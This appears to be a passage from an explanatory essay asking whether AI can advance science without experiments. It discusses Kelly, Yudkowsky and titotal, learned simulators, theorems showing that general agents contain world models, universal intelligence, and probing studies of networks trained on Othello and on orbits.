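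Since ARIA invented the laws, the models had to find them by experiment. But the scoring was lenient, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, so newer models would probably do better. The two models' uneven results suggest that designing experiments is not a single skill, although with so few runs some of the unevenness could be chance.

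A second task bears more directly on skill with algorithms. Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 compounds while paying for each experiment, and in some versions it could write its own optimisation programs. This helped surprisingly little, and Albert sometimes got stuck in long bouts of debugging. Both tasks were easier tests than AI systems face when they run laboratory experiments, because Albert's instruments were only software. It never had to deal with a leaking seal or wait a week for a culture to grow.

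### How far thought can replace data

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out in hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and has nanotechnology within days. Kelly objects that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything published, because the data needed to decide between the hypotheses don't exist yet. Collecting them takes time, since experiments on cells can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster, but someone has to check it against real cells. Kelly still expected AI to speed up science.

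One step in that scenario has since come closer to reality than Kelly suggested. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from DeepMind, accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment on each one. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. AlphaFold extracted more from these data than biologists had, but it depended on the experiments that produced them.

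Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently, which suggests that existing data may hold more than people have learned from it. He imagines a civilisation of unusually clever humans who receive pictures from another universe, one every ten years, encoded in flickering stars. The third picture forces them to revise their theory of that universe's physics, and by the fifth nothing surprises them. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

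Behind this claim stands *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of reasoning that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis $h$ that a computer program can express. If the program is $\ell(h)$ bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability proportional to $2^{-\ell(h)}$, so simpler hypotheses start ahead, and data $d$ then update it:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto 2^{-\ell(h)} \, P(d \mid h)$$

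One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. In principle, a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down could be identified from about 1,000 perfectly informative bits, and a webcam frame contains millions. That makes the claim less absurd than it sounds. But by the same formula, if two hypotheses give the data the same probability, the data do not change the odds between them. As with the two lamps, extra frames help only where the hypotheses make different predictions.

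The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that rival theories of why an apple falls predict almost the same video. A few frames could show that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Steady acceleration fits the theory that masses attract each other, but it also fits a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship, ground that exerts a constant force on everything, or a universe in which objects simply accelerate unless something stops them. Attraction looks like the worst of these explanations, because it requires an unseen object some $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in view. Even someone who guessed attraction would not know how it varies with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre, which no webcam could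 detect.

A film of two apples would look like evidence against Newton, since they fall side by side and not towards each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives an attraction of

$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.7 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

In ten seconds, the gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Filming more apples would not average out the wind, because two apples side by side alter the airflow, which might draw them together. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance hanging from a wire, and an enclosure to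 keep out draughts. As titotal says, an experiment like that has to be done deliberately.

A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a frame records more than the apple's path. Shadows, colours and reflections carry information about light, and puzzles about light first led Einstein to relativity. titotal grants that an AI might notice different colours bending differently, but doubts that it could get much further without knowing, for example, what temperature is.

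Yudkowsky's claim is also weaker than the one titotal attacks, that a superintelligence would think relativity reasonably likely. In another of his essays, Read the Sequences' *Changing the Definition of Science*, the superintelligence reasons from the apple to Newton's laws, becomes dissatisfied with forces that act at a distance, and ends up considering that relativity "might be worth testing". That is a fairly defensible claim about how quickly a superintelligence could invent hypotheses. Someone would still have to run the test, and that is enough for the argument for experiment to hold.

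The later supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes part of Kelly's point. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it spent riding a horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below the hour spent shopping. But If Anyone Builds It also argues that a fast thinker would find ways to shorten the waiting. It could look for the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works under any of its ten best guesses. These are good reasons to expect faster science than Kelly did, but most of them are ways of experimenting better, and the device works only if the truth is among the ten guesses.

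Einstein is the supplement's main example of reasoning that came before new data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers photographed starlight bending around the sun in 1919. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, describes how little other evidence Einstein had. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass, and astronomers had tried to explain Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet. Einstein relied on a thought experiment about how acceleration mimics gravity.

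But thought also misled Einstein. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and Einstein then spent about two years on an incorrect theory. Mercury's orbit was part of the evidence against that theory, and in November 1915 his new equations accounted for it correctly. The measurements of the orbit were decades old, but old data can take the place of a new experiment when they happen to bear on a point where the theories disagree.

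Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds instead that language models can derive consequences from axioms but are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new ones, and that they need physical world models to make it. Some researchers have tried to test this by training models only on old text. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that one model, trained on nothing written after 1899, once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to light quanta, but mostly failed to rediscover modern physics. This is weak evidence about the limits of AI, because far less text survives from before 1900 than today's best models train on. 张 also reports that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős by introducing some small new abstractions, so "structurally incapable" seems too strong, at least in mathematics. In physics, even a successful leap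 would produce only a hypothesis, which would still have to be tested by experiment.

### Practising in a simulator

If experiments are the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is a faster, less expensive substitute. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) considers reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training rewards the ones that succeed. It has worked very well in Go, competition mathematics and coding, where a trial takes almost no time or money. It has done much less for robotics, laboratory science and machine-learning engineering, where a single trial can take minutes to months. Yang concludes that the obstacle is now the time and expense of acting, rather than the learning algorithm. This is probably not the whole explanation, since AI systems do a growing share of machine-learning research even though training runs are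 expensive. Such research still has the other advantages of software, including easy resets and a clear view of what happened.

Slow trials also make learning unstable. By the time the result of an action arrives, training may have updated the system many times, so the result describes the behaviour of an older version. The usual correction multiplies each result by the ratio of the current version's probability of taking the action to the old version's. If each update makes a rare action 5% more likely, the ratio after 100 updates is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$, and one lucky trial can outweigh all the others.

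Yang proposes that systems should practise mostly inside a learned simulator that models what follows from an action, whether the outcome counts as a success, and which tasks are realistic. Real trials would be rare, and each would improve both the system and the simulator. Researchers already do this with video generators that predict the results of a robot's movements, while another model judges whether the simulated attempt worked.

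A simulator of Go is perfect because the rules fully define the game and every consequence of a move is a relation of ideas, but a simulator of glue is a hypothesis about matters of fact. If nobody has tested the glue below minus 20 degrees, a learned simulator will still produce a prediction for minus 40. Training in the simulator can make errors worse, because it rewards any action that scores well there, including actions that succeed only because the simulator overestimates their results. Small errors also accumulate. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 steps are all right is only 37%. Yang acknowledges most of these problems, including the shortage of experimental data and the risk that simulators will fail outside the range of observed data.

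The two-lamp example shows that a simulator needs data on interventions. A simulator trained only on recordings of the untouched machine could learn that B is on 90% of the time when A is on. It might then predict a 90% chance that B will be on after a robot switches A on, which is wrong if B causes A. Yang would supply some of the missing data by inferring people's actions from existing video. That should help, since a person filmed flipping a switch is intervening. But people act for reasons, and a model could miss them. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, for example, so a model that missed the reason could wrongly learn that braking causes crashes.

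In Yang's experiment, the training error of video simulators kept falling as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Training error measures how well a simulator fits its recordings, but by Yang's own standard, the best test is whether a system trained inside the simulator succeeds in the real world without further practice.

Simulators can pass that test where people have already measured the physics well. Some robots have learned to move entirely in simulation, using laws of mechanics that rest on centuries of experiments. So a simulator can apply the results of old experiments to a great many new tasks. It can also help researchers choose the next experiment if it estimates its own uncertainty, as Yang recommends. If a simulator marked its figure for minus forty as a guess, researchers would at least know which joints to freeze and pull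 apart.

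## What theorems show about competence and world models

Anyone who watched a system decide which glue joints to trust could work out how strong it expected each joint to be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices carry enough information to reconstruct a predictive model of its environment. The proof makes no assumption about how engineers designed or trained the agent. The theorem supports the half of the necessity claim that concerns having a model, but how strongly depends on how it defines an environment, a goal and competence.

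### Environments, goals and competence

The environment has finitely many states and actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Suppose a robot tugs at a sticky drawer, and the drawer opens three times in ten. Then $s$ is the robot standing at the closed drawer, $a$ is the tug, $s'$ is the open drawer, and $P_{ss'}(a) = 0.3$. In this setting, a world model is an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every such probability, with a limit on the error of the estimates.

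The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of $n$ of these sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order, and $n$ is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it finds no engineer.

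Even the best strategy sometimes fails in a world with chance in it, so the definition of competence compares the agent with the best possible strategy. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less, an agent with policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best strategy would succeed 60% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time.

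### How choices reveal predictions

In the proof, the agent faces pairs of goals that it cannot achieve together. Suppose the robot must press one of two buttons and then tug at the drawer ten times, closing it whenever it opens. If it presses the left button, it succeeds only if the drawer opens at most $k$ times, and if it presses the right one, only if the drawer opens more than $k$ times. Skill makes no difference after the button press, so the choice of button is a bet on whether the drawer will open more than $k$ times.

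When $k$ is 2, the left button wins 38% of the time and the right button 62%, so the best agent presses right. When $k$ is 3, the left button wins 65% of the time, so the best agent presses left. Someone who had never seen the drawer could infer from this switch that it opens roughly three times in ten. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ would have to switch at the same point, because it needs about a 56% chance of winning at $k = 2$ and the wrong button gives it only 38%. A less competent agent might switch too early or too late, which would make the estimate less precise. A longer series of tugs makes the estimate more precise because the share of successes varies less.

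Repeating this for every combination of state, action and result gives the whole model. Each tug accounts for two sub-goals (getting back to the closed drawer and tugging, then seeing the required result), and the button adds one, so ten tugs make a goal of depth 21. Writing $P$ for $P_{ss'}(a)$, Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never more than

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

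The table gives this limit for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$.

| Depth of goals, $n$ | Largest error if $P = 0.5$ | Largest error if $P = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for a poor success rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best strategy on goals of depth 1,000 must have a model about as accurate as that of the table's agent at depth 100.

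Rare events are an exception. At depth 100, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still count as competent. Competence here is a rate of success, and ignoring a rare disaster barely lowers it. With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error falls below $P$ only when the depth exceeds roughly $2.2/P$, which is about 220 for a one-in-a-hundred event and over two million for a one-in-a-million event. This is a serious gap for physical work, where a very unlikely event, such as a gas leak or a snapped cable, may be the most important one to know about.

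Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The procedure still worked fairly well, so it seems to tolerate uneven competence. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The experiment is not separate evidence that competence requires a model, though, because the researchers built every agent around a learned model.

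### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1. A second theorem in the paper, about agents whose goals all have to come true at the next step, explains why. Even a perfect agent of this kind doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, only which action is most likely to produce a given result. A robot can know that tugging opens the drawer more often than pushing does without knowing whether tugging works 30% or 90% of the time.

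The theorems are consistent with Brooks's view that a robot can consult the world instead of modelling it, as long as the robot only reacts to what is in front of it. But an agent that can carry out a wide range of long tasks on request needs a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that designers cannot avoid the difficulty of learning a model by leaving it out of the design.

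That conclusion holds only in a weak sense of "model". The proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's choices but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses them to plan. The goals in the proof also test knowledge of the probabilities almost directly. It is unsurprising that an agent that bets well on how often a drawer opens has information about that frequency. It would be more surprising if ordinary goals, such as tidying a kitchen, required equally detailed knowledge. Richens and colleagues think that other kinds of task would probably support the same result, but they have not proved it for everyday ones.

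### Which assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and probabilities that never change, and that the agent sees the true state, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. A kitchen breaks most of these conditions. A robot cannot see into a closed cupboard, hinges wear out, and no series of actions turns an omelette back into eggs. A programmer's test environment, with its visible variables and easy resets, comes much closer to meeting them. The theorem therefore fits software better than the physical world, although the necessity claim is about the physical world.

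*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may now choose at random and may see only part of the state. However, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best strategy, and nothing could be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. In the drawer example, the robot would bet on either a run of openings or a run of failures, and the odds could be worked out from the lengths of the two runs at which it switched its bet. The environment still has to be finite and unchanging, with every state within reach.

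The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no deadline, so an agent wandering at random will eventually reach the drawer and tug it often enough. The agent needs understanding only for its first choice. Cifuentes points this out and adds that the result might fail if speed mattered. Speed does matter in most physical tasks. The result does fail for some environments if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent could achieve all such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about how the world works.

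### Agents that cope with a changed world

In all of this, the goals vary and the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had instead studied a fixed task in a changing environment.

The sealed machine whose two lamps agree 90% of the time illustrates their result. Suppose an agent can bet that lamp B is on, winning 1 point if it is and losing 2 if it is not. While nobody touches the machine, an agent that sees lamp A on should take the bet, because it gains $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ points on average. It does not need to know which lamp controls the other. Now suppose the agent learns that someone has switched A on by hand. The bet is just as good if A controls B, but if B controls A, then B is on only half the time and the agent would lose half a point on average. An agent that bets well before and after the intervention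 must have information about which lamp controls the other.

Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this for an agent that makes good decisions after any of a very large set of changes to its environment and knows what has changed. For almost all tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the network of causes and effects among the variables that affect its success, including variables it cannot observe. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides perfectly, and the largest possible error grows in proportion to any small shortfall.

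Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who judges which patients are most at risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't learn about the new ward by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse, so they must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor would need similar knowledge. This standard is very demanding because it covers changes to every relevant variable. A doctor who faced only a few kinds of change could know less. The proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a bet or a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

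Richens and colleagues point out in the later paper that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to cope with new goals. Transition probabilities are enough for planning towards any goal, but they generally do not reveal which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent cannot learn this from recordings of the untouched lamps unless it starts with further assumptions about how causes work. This also gives some support to the other half of the necessity claim, about needing a means of testing, although other people could carry out the interventions.

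### A model of which world?

Each of these theorems is about a model of the environment in which the agent is competent. For an agent that writes programs, the states are the contents of files and memory, the actions are edits and commands, and a typical goal is to make a failing test pass without breaking the others. If such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, it must have a model of what edits and commands do. The theorems don't show whether it knows facts about the physical world, such as that wet leaves are slippery.

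The same is true within a single environment. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) treats an agent's choices as bets and requires good performance only on average, not on every goal. The paper shows that if an agent cannot tell two histories apart, and the right bet is clearly different after each, it must do badly after at least one of them. For example, a robot that cannot remember whether it locked a drawer will bet the same way in both cases. But Nayebi calls necessity "task-relative", and a robot whose tasks never involve a locked drawer does not need this memory.

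Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved a related result for agents that are competent with only some actions in some states. These agents must have a model of those combinations, but not necessarily of others. A robot might have to know what happens when it closes its gripper next to a block, but not when it does so from across the room.

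Leaving things out of a world model can even help an agent plan. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of actions in a simulated task with three blocks. A search that considered every action found no successful plan within its budget of four simulations, but it needed 2.75 on average when the language model first picked out the actions that seemed feasible. The test was small, with four runs of each method, but it suggests that an agent may have good reason not to model more of the world than its tasks require.

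These theorems don't show that a programming agent lacks a model of the physical world. They set a minimum for what an agent must know, and a language model that writes code may have learned plenty from text about physical things such as wet leaves. What belongs to an agent's environment also depends on what counts as success. If an agent writes braking software for a car and succeeds only when the car stops in time, its environment includes tyres and wet roads. If it succeeds whenever the software passes a set of tests, it needs a model of the tests, and needs to know only as much about tyres as the tests require.

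The theorems strengthen the necessity claim for someone who counts physical tasks as part of general intelligence. If the proofs extend to environments as messy as the real world, an agent that could handle a wide range of long physical tasks would have to contain information about how physical things behave. Richens and colleagues also argue that an agent that cannot learn in advance how its environment works will have to learn some of it while acting there, no faster than the environment responds.

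### Intelligence across all computable worlds

Universal intelligence avoids favouring any one environment by including every computable one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

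$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The weights resemble those in Solomonoff induction, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

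These weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits these four numbers equally well but gives 58 as the fifth.

Physical reality has no special place in this sum. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that a computer could not simulate the universe, so it may well be one of the environments. But if its shortest description took 1,000 bits, its weight would be $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, and an agent could be helpless in the physical world with almost no effect on its score. An agent scores well by learning quickly in environments it does not know in advance. If it could do this in a great many environments, it would be building world models all the time, and it might soon learn to handle physical objects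 if it had a body. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that, and it gives no extra credit for knowing physics at the start.

 

The weights are open to challenge because they depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and someone could choose a language in which the laws of physics have a short description. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Legg and Veness (2011) also note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure's true value, so turning it into a usable test is not straightforward.

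Some preference among worlds is unavoidable, however. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, shows that if every possible world counts equally, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other on average. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each night for five nights, which allows 32 possible records. The rule "the fifth night will be like the fourth" is right in 16 of them, and so is the rule "the fifth night will be the opposite of the fourth". A learner can beat chance only in worlds that suit its *inductive bias*, its tendency to assume certain kinds of pattern when the data fit several.

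Skill with algorithms could still carry over to physical problems. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible worlds, and most of those are noise, which neither software nor physical reality much resembles. In both, large things consist of smaller parts and the same few rules apply repeatedly, so a learner that expected such patterns could do well in both. But one wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a slightly softer tyre usually grips only slightly differently. A learner suited to the exactness of code might therefore be slow to learn about tyres, and the theorem doesn't show how slow.

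## Experiments with models trained in small worlds whose laws are known

An experimenter can measure what a particular learner tends to assume by writing down the rules of a very simple world, generating a lot of data from it, and training a network on the data without giving it the rules. The network's good predictions could still come from shortcuts, but an experimenter who knows the rules can look for them inside the network, or give it a new task that would be easy for a system that had learned them.

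### The network that learned Othello moves

Spiegel's example of a shortcut, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, began as evidence for the opposite view. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only the names of squares, such as A4, and no information about how they are arranged on the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible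 games.

To find out whether the network represented the board internally, Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small second network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, and the first network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

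Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. They could flip a disc by making a single addition to the network's activity at each layer. After such an edit, the network averaged 0.1 mistakes about which moves were now legal, compared with 2.7 without the edit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven different language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

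So the network has a world model, though only of a board. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. It seems to rely on many local rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. They found that short decision trees describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The rest probably take part in computations spread across many neurons. In the second half of a game, the network often settles on the legal moves before it has the whole board right, so it probably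 has some way of finding them that doesn't need the full board.

A collection of local rules may still be a model. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also consists of many local checks, and a computer that ran them all at once would look much like this network. It is more useful to ask whether the information can be used for anything besides predicting the next move.

### Kepler without Newton

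Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a star in a single plane. They recorded the positions once a week in half the systems and every six months in the others. To turn positions into tokens, they cut each axis into 7,000 intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

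Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. One step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet in place. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

To test whether this network used Newton's description of the world, Vafa and colleagues then used their *inductive bias probe*. The probe, which draws on Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, examines how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task.

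The probe is easiest to follow in the smallest of their worlds, in which a walker moves along a row of five squares. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The probe has five steps:

1. The experimenter decides what counts as the state of the world. Here it is the walker's current square, so "right, right, left" and "right" lead to the same state.
2. The experimenter gives each state a label of 0 or 1 at random and picks 100 histories as examples.
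3. A copy of the trained network gets a little further training, called *fine-tuning*, to output the labels of these examples.
4. The copy labels other histories.
5. The experimenter repeats this with 100 different sets of labels and compares the results.

If the network relies on the walker's square, two histories that end on the same square should get the same label every time, even if they look nothing alike. Two histories that end on different squares should often get different labels. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state after history $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label from the copy that trained on examples $D$. The two scores are then based on

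$$\Pr\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The first measures how well the network respects states, and the second measures how well it distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that gave every history the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

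For the solar systems, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are random weighted sums of these numbers. The orbit network did badly compared with an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the state directly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### A different law of gravity for each sample

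A more concrete test was to fine-tune the network to predict the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues first did this for the planets of our own solar system, revealing 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and looked for the law behind its predictions by *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Here is Newton's law beside the formula for the second sample:

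$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

The second formula contains neither the distance $r$ nor the second mass. Since the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, the force it gives varies by less than a factor of two. In the simulations, the planets' average distances from their star ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, a range over which Newton's force falls by a factor of nearly 20,000. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

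Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so if the network's predictions were mostly error, the senseless formulas may describe that error. They are good evidence that the network applied no consistent law of gravity, but weaker evidence that it had learned five separate laws.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. Newton's formula requires the planet's mass, which barely affects these orbits, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall alike. The oracle was given the mass, but the network had only positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two forces from each test system during fine-tuning. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and got $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong. In the test on our solar system, they had scaled the forces so that they didn't depend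 on the planet's mass. The missing masses therefore don't explain the whole failure.

### States that allow the same moves

On the row of five squares, every step the transformer predicted was legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's top predictions were legal, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. This was no better than the same kind of network with no previous training on Othello, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

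Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were merging states that allow the same next moves. A walker on the second, third or fourth square can step either way or pause, so a network that predicts only the next step has no immediate need to tell these squares apart. The Othello scores fit this explanation. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

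*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this to how training adjusts a network. If a square affects the next legal moves, errors in predicting the next move directly push the network to represent that square. Training pushes it to represent other squares only indirectly, partly because later predictions may use them. The network also uses the same parameters throughout the game, so what it learns for move 30 affects what it computes at move 12. Probes recovered the squares that don't affect the next move, but less accurately. Training to predict the next move therefore produces a model of the whole board that is weaker for those squares.

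The appendix to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports a result that makes the Othello failure look less severe. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. The first network evidently had information about the board that it could use for a new task. The random labels in the probe are a stranger task than counting discs. A learner that represents a board square by square will tend to give similar boards the same label. This lowers its score for distinguishing states, but would help in most real tasks. Still, across the five types of network they trained, those with better probe scores tended to do better at the new tasks.

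### How the design decides between Kepler and Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network had failed for reasons that were easy to fix. They began with the 7,000 intervals, each of which is a separate token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn the order of the intervals from data. They examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that the best linear fit from its token representations to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In this fit, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters.

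They studied the cause with smaller networks trained on simple waves. With $V$ tokens for position and $D$ tokens of training data, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of intervals therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 intervals, extra data eventually improved the map much less than this relationship implies, and cutting the number of intervals to 128 helped far more. They say a poor map makes it impossible to recover gravity, which seems too strong. The original network predicted orbits almost perfectly, so it must have had good information about position in some less direct form.

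Another option is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise (0.1, where typical orbits were 0.5 to 2 units in size), networks using plain coordinates predicted better than the best networks using tokens, whatever the amount of data.

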